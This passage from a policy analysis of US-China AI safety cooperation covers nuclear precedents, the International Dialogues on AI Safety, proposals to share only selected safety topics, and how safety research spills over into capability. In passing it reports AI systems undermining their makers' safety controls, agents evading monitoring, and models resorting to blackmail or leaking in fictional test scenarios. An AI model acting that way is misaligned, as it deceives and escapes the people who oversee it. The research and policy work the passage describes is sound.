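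The Americans had even less contact with Pakistan to build on, and they doubted that the locks would make anyone safer. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes their fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness once it had firmer control over them. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials worried about a hidden "kill switch" in any American technology fitted to their warheads. Washington gave Pakistan simpler equipment instead, such as night-vision goggles.

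### How well the precedent fits AI

RAND concludes that the United States should engage Chinese AI experts now, because later cooperation may depend on it. The four cases support this, though the famous Soviet case supports it least. The disclosure in that case worked largely because the idea was simple enough to need little trust. Russia in the 1990s is a better precedent for building relationships early.

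Some AI safety advice is as simple as the first lock. A Chinese laboratory could follow the rule "Do not connect an agent to the internet while you are testing whether it can break into computers" without any American help. A system that reliably detects misbehavior among thousands of agents is closer to the later locks. To help a rival build one, engineers would have to explain how their own agents work and how those agents have evaded monitoring, which is information that the rival or a hacker could want for other reasons.

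Some AI safety methods make a system more useful, whereas a nuclear lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to carry them out. Imbrie and Kania raised the same fear about military AI that there was about Pakistan's weapons. However, Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

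In 1962 the American government owned the locks and could decide to talk about them, but much of the knowledge about advanced AI belongs to companies and universities. Governments have the authority to handle a crisis, and Xiao calls this split an "expertise-authority gap". Official talks alone will not close it, because the officials may not know enough about the systems. This is a strong reason to preserve contact between researchers. Xiao suggests they meet online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without worrying about their next visa.

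RAND's commentary falls well short of recommending coupling as a default. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. The nuclear cases therefore give good reason to know the other side's specialists, but little reason to keep AI research ties open in general.

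### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have tried to build such relationships without waiting for their governments. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Each meeting lasts a few days and produces a statement that participants sign as individuals. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

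| Meeting | What the participants agreed | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance are needed to prevent unacceptable risks from frontier models | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | The four founders, Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research |
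| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good"; states should prepare jointly for emergencies, demand proof of safety from developers and fund research on checking such claims | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' safety controls; red lines should be verifiable, with an international body to coordinate | The four founders, Hinton, a co-founder of StepFun |
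| London, 2026 | States should act together against the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | The four founders |

The statements became more specific over time. In the first, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists asked governments to "rein in reckless competition" but said little about how. At Venice the scientists proposed that developers show their national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. They also suggested enforcing this by closing markets to those who do not meet global standards, an idea included in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The London statement included a testable prediction that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack abilities that only states had before.

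Chinese companies sent senior people to the dialogues, including leaders of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and StepFun, two of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in 2026. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed at Venice and Shanghai, but nobody on the first four lists of signatories gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as an affiliation. The dialogues have therefore done more to connect leading academics in both countries than to connect the companies that build the most capable models.

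### Collection, delay and talk without action

Critics of these contacts say that a rival can use them to collect secrets. Advocates of coupling can hardly deny this, since they recommend talks as a source of insight into China. China Focus urges Washington to treat unofficial dialogues as "intelligence, not concession". Each side learns something, so the risk is that it gives away more than it gets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this risk depends on the subject. Comparing definitions of "loss of control" reveals very little, but engineers who compare monitoring software may reveal a great deal. An accusation of spying can also destroy a relationship that took years to build, as happened with the American-Chinese nuclear laboratory exchanges.

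A government might also use talks to delay new sanctions, by suggesting that they would spoil the atmosphere. Xiao does recommend that both countries avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. An advocate of chip controls could fairly object that this makes restraint a condition of talking. Washington did not hold back in September 2026, when it published its distillation accusations shortly before planned talks. The talks continued anyway, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported two weeks later in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. One episode does not prove that Beijing will always tolerate pressure, but it does show that dialogue need not prevent the United States from applying it.

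Scientists' statements have not constrained anyone either. The Beijing red lines would have prohibited AI that enables cyberattacks. Two years later Anthropic, whose employee Bowman had signed the Venice statement, released Mythos, a model with what Chow calls "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities". In September 2025, a year after the Venice statement called for global institutions, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

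Chinese leaders sound more receptive. MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected official statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include a call by Premier Li Qiang for a global framework "as soon as possible". Some Chinese participants in the dialogues also work close to the state, which gives them a route to its leaders. But China Focus notes that these ties make American colleagues wonder whether they are hearing an independent opinion or an official message. Xiao also concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed official talks.

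The hardest objection to answer is that dialogue may replace action. Leaders can meet and praise cooperation without changing how any company tests its models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how meetings multiplied while the two governments moved further apart. China Focus attributes part of the gap to Washington, where the researchers who attend the dialogues rarely mix with the specialists who brief Congress on AI. Even the glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has no regular route into the American standards agency.

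Advocates of coupling reply that it is worth building a habit of talking even before there is an agreement to sign. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in *Before the first AI crisis*, written after a presidential summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Their argument is convincing for emergencies, when officials need to know whom to call and whether to believe the answer, but less so for the routine work of making models safer. Five meetings of eminent scientists have produced good proposals, but no government has yet made the red lines binding on its own companies.

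## The case for cooperating only on selected safety topics

Selective cooperation suits people who worry about a Chinese AI agent breaking into American power stations but don't want American engineers to write papers with Chinese ones. Its supporters agree that the two countries should exchange only what makes accidents and crimes less likely, but they disagree about which exchanges are safe.

The oldest of four influential versions of this case is the 2019 brief by Imbrie and Kania, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, which proposed practical measures for the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces. A RAND commentary of January 2025 recommends rules for managing risk over technical exchange. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel",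 in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two share information about threats and methods without adopting common rules. These three propose exchanges that could begin at once, while a 2026 RAND paper covers how to prepare for cooperation that may come later.

| Version | What the countries exchange | What they withhold | Who takes part | What would change the amount |
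|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and Kania | Definitions, research reviews, testing methods; later, perhaps, failsafe designs | Research that either country is unwilling to share | Scholars and former officials, then serving officials, eventually armed forces | More if early projects work |
| RAND, 2025 | Risk-management rules, red lines, experience of incident reporting | Technical safety methods | Safety institutes and similar bodies | More if new dangers require it |
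| Sheehan | Emerging threats, ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities | Methods that mainly add capability | Officials; unofficial experts on less sensitive subjects | Less if Beijing only wants chips |

### What to share

RAND keeps technical work off its list because many safety methods, like its cyberattack test, have a second use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that score higher. This can teach a model to refuse to help a poisoner. It can also make the model follow other instructions better, and RAND points out that a government could use it to instil party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models has, in a few cases, inspired designs that make models more efficient but no safer. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

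Sheehan accepts some of that risk. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because there is no common scale for safety and capability, and even a small gain in a dangerous skill could matter a great deal. If American developers already use the technique, sharing it would also narrow their lead.

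Sheehan's main example is testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Such tests raise the same problem as RAND's cyberattack test. If the details seem too dangerous to share, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead. This is close to RAND's advice, so the two proposals might differ less in practice than on paper.

It may be better to choose topics by what a conversation could leak than by whether its subject is technical. Guest and Williams (2024) did this for unofficial dialogues in *Topics for track IIs*. They worry about leaking knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems and information about how capable a country's systems already are. Their list includes some technical methods that add little capability, such as software that detects potentially hazardous behavior by an AI system. RAND's rule would exclude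 these methods. Yet even a nontechnical account of which research areas a company is investing in may reveal what its models can do. The drawback is that someone has to judge every topic separately.

Imbrie and Kania were thinking mainly of military accidents. In their companion article for CSET, they imagine a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone getting lost and entering another country's waters. They suggest that researchers begin with shared definitions and reviews of existing work, then collaborate on selected subjects such as verification and validation standards for autonomous vehicles. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, also lists understanding how each country weighs false alarms against missed targets as a measure.

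Suppose two navies tell each other how their software handles uncertain contacts. One navy's software holds fire unless it is almost certain what it has detected, while the other's treats every doubtful contact as hostile. A captain who knows this will keep further away from the second navy's ships. The navies can share this information without revealing their code. But even this exchange carries a risk, because the cautious navy has told a potential attacker that it will hesitate.

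### Who would talk

The four versions are closest on testing, or at least on the rules around it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also recommends starting with tests for extreme risks, which it compares to crash tests for cars. It adds that models, unlike cars, change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. A test that works this year may therefore miss something next year. To keep their tests useful, two countries would need people who met regularly, not just a single exchange of documents.

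Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would give this job to technical experts inside government agencies. Imbrie and Kania would start with unofficial talks, then add meetings that mix officials with outside experts. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more scientists in both kinds of meeting and a leading role for America's national laboratories, which include their employer, Sandia. If talks with Beijing prove impossible, they suggest working on international rules with Britain and Japan instead.

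It is less clear who could act on what these experts learned. Suppose American testers find that an open Chinese model gives real help in making a nerve agent. They would need to reach an office in Beijing that understands the result and can make the developer respond. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese government and military bodies with a stake in the matter, as well as newer technical networks, but finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The United States has a similar problem. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it.

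RAND argued in 2025 that the lack of an official Chinese safety institute need not be an obstacle to cooperation, because other Chinese institutions were doing similar work. China has since set up a counterpart to the Western institutes (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). RAND was probably right about exchanging information on risk management, but a research network lacks the authority to stop a dangerous release.

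American officials may also fail to use what unofficial talks produce. According to CSET's article, no single office in Washington seemed to keep track of these talks. The article recommended linking them more closely to official talks.

### When to do more, and when to stop

Sheehan argues that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that regards safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Brookings also recommends discussing export controls separately, and leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Excluding chip controls keeps the safety talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but it may also remove Beijing's main reason to attend.

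In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, went further and proposed that the two governments define in advance what kind of "genuine security threat" from frontier AI would lead them to slow development. That would turn an exchange of information into something closer to a conditional promise. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause".

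RAND's 2026 paper offers a way to avoid choosing now. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the paper starts from the premise that preserving "strategic optionality", the freedom to work with China later, serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. If AI agents were shutting down hospitals in both countries, officials with a contingency plan would already know which experts could speak to the Chinese and what they could reveal, instead of having to decide during the emergency.

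Washington could do much of that preparation even if Beijing refused to talk. But people on the two sides would not get to know each other through planning alone, so keeping the option open probably requires some exchange now, as RAND's earlier commentary advised.

### What "de-risk, not to decouple" covers

On 10 November 2026 Bessent told a gala in New York that the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple". He was talking about trade, although the phrase sounds like selective cooperation. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the speech covered better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American soybeans and coal. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports his complaint that Americans had grown too dependent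 on imports.

Only part of this reasoning applies to research. A country that depends on a foreign supplier can protect itself by making more at home. But advocates of restricting research ties mostly fear that knowledge will flow out, and doing more research at home does not prevent that. Sorting by sensitivity does apply to research. The two governments are picking out "non-sensitive" goods for easier trade, much as Simon and Wagner would put earthquake research on a green list.

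In the same speech, Bessent separately described an AI policy that amounts to selective cooperation. In a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, the governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. They would also set up an incident channel. Neither account of the speech mentions joint papers, visiting students or university partnerships, so the speech is not evidence that the administration wants to keep them.

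The administration's other actions also point towards a narrow policy. Tsinghua CISS notes that Bessent had earlier floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when the two presidents agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

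### Whether the boundary leaks

Advocates of restriction doubt that anyone can keep cooperation within such limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that international frameworks for technology with both civilian and military uses tend to spread it. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's proposal of 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing this argument.)

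The precedent is a serious warning about sharing technology and training people, but it has little bearing on officials comparing rules for incident reports, because those rules don't help anyone build a more capable model. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on any agreement, but Sheehan's version sets no binding limits for China to break. China could still gain more than it gives by listening carefully and saying little, which is why Imbrie and Kania wanted each side to offer about as much as it receives.

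Werbach argues that cooperation would be limited even if nothing leaked, because many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are also valuable to armies and intelligence agencies. Neither government is likely to give these up, so the list of shared topics may leave out some of the abilities that each country most fears in the other's hands.

### Whether narrow talks build trust

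Advocates of coupling can object that a few meetings on testing will not create the trust that American and Russian weapons scientists had. Agreement about the danger has not been enough to build trust either. Tsinghua CISS observes that suspicion between the two governments has grown alongside their agreement. It attributes this partly to China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which some in Washington see as a rival institution, and to the dispute over distillation.

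Sheehan replies that trust is unnecessary. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, the Americans should not simply believe them, but can ask detailed questions to tell whether the officials have thought hard about it. This is useful, though officials who understand a risk may still decide to take it.

Countries can work together closely even if they cooperate on only one subject. Gupta recalls the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, for which American and Soviet engineers worked closely for years on the single task of getting their spacecraft to dock in orbit. This suggests that trust depends more on how people work together than on how many subjects they discuss. If so, RAND's preference for non-technical topics has a drawback, because comparing risk-management documents gives specialists few chances to see how good their counterparts are.

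Sheehan also expects the race to calm if the rivals see more of each other's safety work. In theory, the effect of seeing each other's capabilities is less certain. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of technology races. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In the other, it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of getting the technology first. Both models rest on strong simplifying assumptions, but they give a reason to share information about safeguards without revealing how far ahead or behind a country is.

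### The facts in dispute

The choice between restriction, coupling and selective cooperation turns largely on five questions of fact:

- How much does shared safety research add to a rival's capability, and how soon would the rival have discovered the same methods alone?
- Have existing restrictions slowed China's progress, and what have they cost in safety research and in knowledge of Chinese work?
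- Do both countries, and especially their armed forces, want explainable and well-tested systems for their own reasons?
- Can each side detect a broken promise without learning secrets that the other has good reason to keep?
- Will companies and governments keep to a shared safety standard when they could get ahead by dropping it?

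## Whether shared safety research makes a rival more capable

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The main objection to joint safety work is that an American laboratory that helps a Chinese one make its models safer also helps it catch up, and the strength of this objection depends on how large spillovers are. The evidence is a few cases, one systematic expert assessment, and several sets of test scores that bear on the question indirectly.

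### Training on human feedback

Some safety methods also make models more capable. Both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Raters prefer harmless answers, but they also prefer correct and complete ones. A rater who compares two computer programs will prefer the one that works, so the training that makes a model safer can also make it a better programmer. A developer could reduce this effect by asking raters to judge only whether an answer is harmful, but the product would probably be less useful.

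An American laboratory that explained the basic method today would reveal very little. The Chinese company Tencent already trains its models with several stages of reinforcement learning, as it describes in its 2025 language model report, *Hunyuan-TurboS*. Chinese developers could still benefit only from refinements they have not yet found.

### Tests that double as training targets

A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks might consist of a hundred deliberately vulnerable servers, each with a hidden file, and a program that checks whether the model has found the file. Training a model to attack servers requires much the same things: tasks that the model can attempt thousands of times and an automatic way to score each attempt. RAND warned that developers could repurpose tests for such training, but it cites no case of anyone doing so.

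Bucknall and colleagues add that a test can help even a developer who never trains a model on it, because the scores show which changes are making the model better at attacking. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and anyone can use the methods they find. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the phrase in their standing instructions.

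These problems mostly concern tests of dangerous skills. Two laboratories could compare ways to detect test questions that have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its scores, without teaching each other anything about cyberattacks.

### Insights that improve design

RAND gives no example of interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings, leading to a more efficient design. The best-documented case began with a 2022 Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which described a small mechanism inside language models.

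Most language models are Transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw on earlier parts of a text. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Zhou", for example, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Zhou" after the next "Inspector". Redwood Research, another American group, checked the finding by replacing one such head's behavior with a simple rule of this kind. The rule preserved about 65 per cent of the head's contribution to the model's predictions.

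Attention takes a lot of computation because the model compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size, so their work grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. But they used to be much worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used puzzles based on the induction-head research to find out why. In one puzzle, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a marker earlier in a sequence. A small attention model always got it right. Two existing state space designs scored 36 and 7 per cent, where guessing would score 5.

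The researchers then built a layer called H3 to supply the missing abilities. One part stores the last few symbols. When the marker appears, a multiplication passes the next symbol to a second part, which stores it until the marker appears again. H3 solved the puzzle every time. On ordinary English, it performed almost as well as a Transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than a Transformer. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, describes H3 as the first to close most of the gap with Transformers.

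Some safety researchers were alarmed. A forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a previously mostly theoretical danger. Another post, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, quotes Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author, who reported that the researchers behind two capability papers had confirmed the induction-head work was a core motivation. But the case study also expressed doubt that this type of design would ever lead the field, and one commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no such advance had contributed to a leading model.

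That reply is now out of date. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) simplified H3's design and let the model keep or discard information depending on the input, using induction heads as one of its two guiding examples. The resulting model generated text five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS has 57 layers of Mamba's successor and 7 of attention. It runs 1.8 times as fast as the company's previous model, a pure Transformer, and ranked among the top seven models on a public leaderboard in 2025.

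The link between Anthropic's finding and Tencent's model is inferred from citations. Interpretability research identified a weakness, but the design also drew on years of other work on state space models, and someone might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads. The case is still good evidence that safety research can end up making a rival's models cheaper to run.

Tencent's use of published research is much weaker evidence against joint research, because Anthropic and the designers of H3 and Mamba published their results, and Tencent could use them without American collaborators. Only secrecy would have prevented this, and it would also have slowed the American researchers who build on one another's work.

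Interpretability can also help engineers directly. *HydraHead* (2026) measured which of a model's 448 attention heads the model needed to find a fact in a long text. Only 29 were critical, and the paper classed 407, about 91 per cent, as safe to replace with a kind that needs less computation. It confirmed the ranking by comparing the damage from disabling the most important heads with the damage from disabling random ones.

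One commenter on the case study suggested that interpretability researchers concentrate on models' values, because a general account of how models work helps capability researchers more. Others answered that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Research on models' values is probably the safer choice for cooperation with a rival, even if broad research does more for safety in the end.

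### Four topics and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety topics rivals could work on together, and considered four risks:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** The work may create new capabilities for everyone, which is unwelcome to a country that wanted them for itself.
- **Advancing the rival relative to oneself.** The rival may learn something the leader already knew, or gain from resources that the leader provides for the project.
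- **Exposing secrets.** Experts who want to estimate how much damage AI-enabled attacks could do to a power grid, for instance, may have to describe the grid's weak points.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

They examined these risks for four topics. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computing clusters. Evaluations measure what models can do and how safe they are.

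| Topic | Global frontier | Rival's relative gain | Secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: they confirm claims about a system and do not improve it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that both already know | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware checks may reveal sensitive details, though some methods avoid this | Minimal to moderate: a rival could plant a backdoor to fake compliance, but open development makes it easier to find |
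| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what both know | Minimal: the parties can avoid subjects that touch on national security | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, though states sometimes push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools are useful, though not critical, for capability research | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools too, but partners may notice this on a shared system | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national infrastructure | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared compute or tamper with the system |
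| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: ways to draw out a model's abilities add little compared with work aimed at improving them | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn how to get more out of its own models | Moderate: tests for weapons or cyberattack skills need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: test questions carry little risk, but joint testing may give access to models |

They conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols are easier topics for rivals to work on together, but they don't advise against the other two, infrastructure and evaluations. The risk depends more on the specific project than on its category. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, counts as infrastructure but probably exposes no secrets. A test for biased answers is an evaluation, but it requires none of the specialist knowledge that goes into a test for chemical weapons.

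The verdicts are the judgements of 22 experts, not measurements. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the group is not neutral about cooperation, although its reasons are easy to check. The experts acknowledge that they did not assess the benefits of each topic. Protocols may score well because they transfer little knowledge, and for the same reason they may do less than joint evaluations to make models safer.

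The four topics also leave out training methods and interpretability, which have produced some of the clearest spillovers. Someone could accept every verdict in the table and still refuse to share a new training method with Chinese engineers.

### What test scores show

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best separated the models. They used this sum, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores, as each model's capability score.

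The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In every row below, a higher score on the safety benchmark means a safer model.

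| What the safety benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
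| Behaving ethically in text-based games | about −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Bias benchmarks were nearly independent of it, and jailbreak resistance had only a weak negative correlation with it. For calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the result depended on the measure. One measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy and the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right at a given level of confidence. The second term shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, so a better-informed model can get a better Brier score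 without judging its own uncertainty any better.

A high correlation shows that safety scores and capability rise together, usually because better models do better on both kinds of test. It does not show that safety research makes models more capable, so none of these figures measures spillover. To measure it, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the results. Sheehan's rule of sharing techniques that add much safety and little capability works only if someone has made that comparison.

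The correlations are still useful for choosing what to share. As a Chinese developer's models improve, they will probably get better at avoiding common misconceptions without American help. General progress did not make models more resistant to jailbreaks in 2024, so help with jailbreak resistance could improve safety more. The study did not cover interpretability because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

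The models in the study are now old, but later work mostly supports the idea that greater capability does not improve every kind of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and copying themselves. Its safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with the models' ratings on a popular leaderboard.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). They were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, so capability and safety were negatively correlated there (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 and the blackmail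 correlation moved to −0.16, but the uncertainty is wide enough that both changes may be due to chance. Models with similar capability scores but different developers often differed in safety, which suggests that safety depends a lot on developers' choices.

Low correlations with capability need more caution than high ones, because a safety test that measures nothing consistently will also show a low correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label usually ranked models in a similar order, while safety tests for refusal or bias often did not. The tests may still be sound, since "bias" covers many things. But two governments that agreed to share methods for reducing bias could pick different tests and disagree about whether a method had worked.

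### What a delay is worth

If Chinese researchers would eventually find most safety methods themselves, withholding one only delays them. The value of that delay depends on how much AI improves in the meantime, and RAND expects a lead of months to matter more if progress speeds up. If two countries start level, a measure of AI ability doubles every 12 months, and withholding a method stops the rival's progress for six, the leader's models end up about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If ability doubles every two months, the same delay makes them eight times as capable. Withholding one method would rarely stop a rival's progress completely, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it would still grow with the pace of progress.

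Faster progress may also shorten the time the rival needs to find a withheld method. If AI researchers cut that time from six months to one, the leader's advantage in the faster race falls back to 1.4. Withholding a method therefore helps the leader most when AI speeds up the leader's research but not the rival's, perhaps because the rival lacks the chips to run many AI researchers. Supporters of chip controls, who also argue for secrecy, hope to create that situation.

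Past spillovers were slow. More than two and a half years passed between the induction-head paper and Tencent's report, even though all the work in between was public. A few months of secrecy at the start would probably have made little difference to Tencent. This may not be true now that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Amodei argued in September 2026.

A delay also has a downside, because it leaves the rival's models without the safety method for those months. If the method makes models harder to jailbreak, criminals everywhere have longer to misuse an unprotected Chinese model, and the faster AI improves, the more harm that model can do. Keeping such a method secret could easily hurt the United States more than it helps. A technique for drawing out a model's full skill at cyberattacks is probably better kept secret, because sharing it would give a rival a dangerous ability sooner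 and do little to protect anyone.

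## What restrictions have done to research, progress and safety so far

Joint research between the United States and China has shrunk since the late 2010s, and some of the scientists who depended on it have done worse. It is much harder to tell whether restrictions slowed Chinese AI or made it less safe. The United States tightened limits on people and partnerships from 2018 and added chip controls in 2022, while China was training large numbers of its own researchers, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

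### How far the ties have shrunk

The decline in joint research is clearest for science as a whole. Simon and Wagner's paper for the Quincy Institute reports that American and Chinese scientists wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022. Between 2017 and 2024, American scientists' joint papers with the European Union rose by 21 per cent and those with India nearly doubled, so Americans were not giving up foreign partners in general.

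In AI the peak came a little later, in 2019. The Wire China reported that date from an analysis by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) of 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025. They call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also gives 2019 as the peak for joint research on critical technologies, although the United States is still China's largest partner. In machine learning, the share of papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links this to a fall in American-Chinese papers, mainly on the grounds that the two declines coincide.

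Some counts of joint papers look better. WIRED found that joint papers at NeurIPS have recently fallen as a share of the total but not in number. The National wrote in January 2025 that research partnerships "continue to thrive", but its figure of 46,000 joint AI papers covered a decade, which would hide a recent fall.

Simon and Wagner also sorted joint papers by topic. Over ten years, papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 per cent, while those on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78 per cent. They interpret this as a deliberate retreat from sensitive subjects. But joint papers on topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by theme, fell by 51 per cent and those on a method of water treatment by 46 per cent, and neither subject is obviously sensitive. AI researchers change subjects quickly, so some of the fall in neural network papers may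 have happened only because they moved to work with a different label.

The two countries had also been collaborating less, relative to how much research each was doing, since long before 2018. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They estimated how many papers each pair of countries would have written together if countries had chosen partners at random, given each country's number of partners and joint papers. They then subtracted this expected number from the real one and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the random results vary. For example, if the expected number is 1,000, the standard deviation is 50 and two countries wrote 850 joint papers, their score is (850 − 1,000) / 50 = −3.

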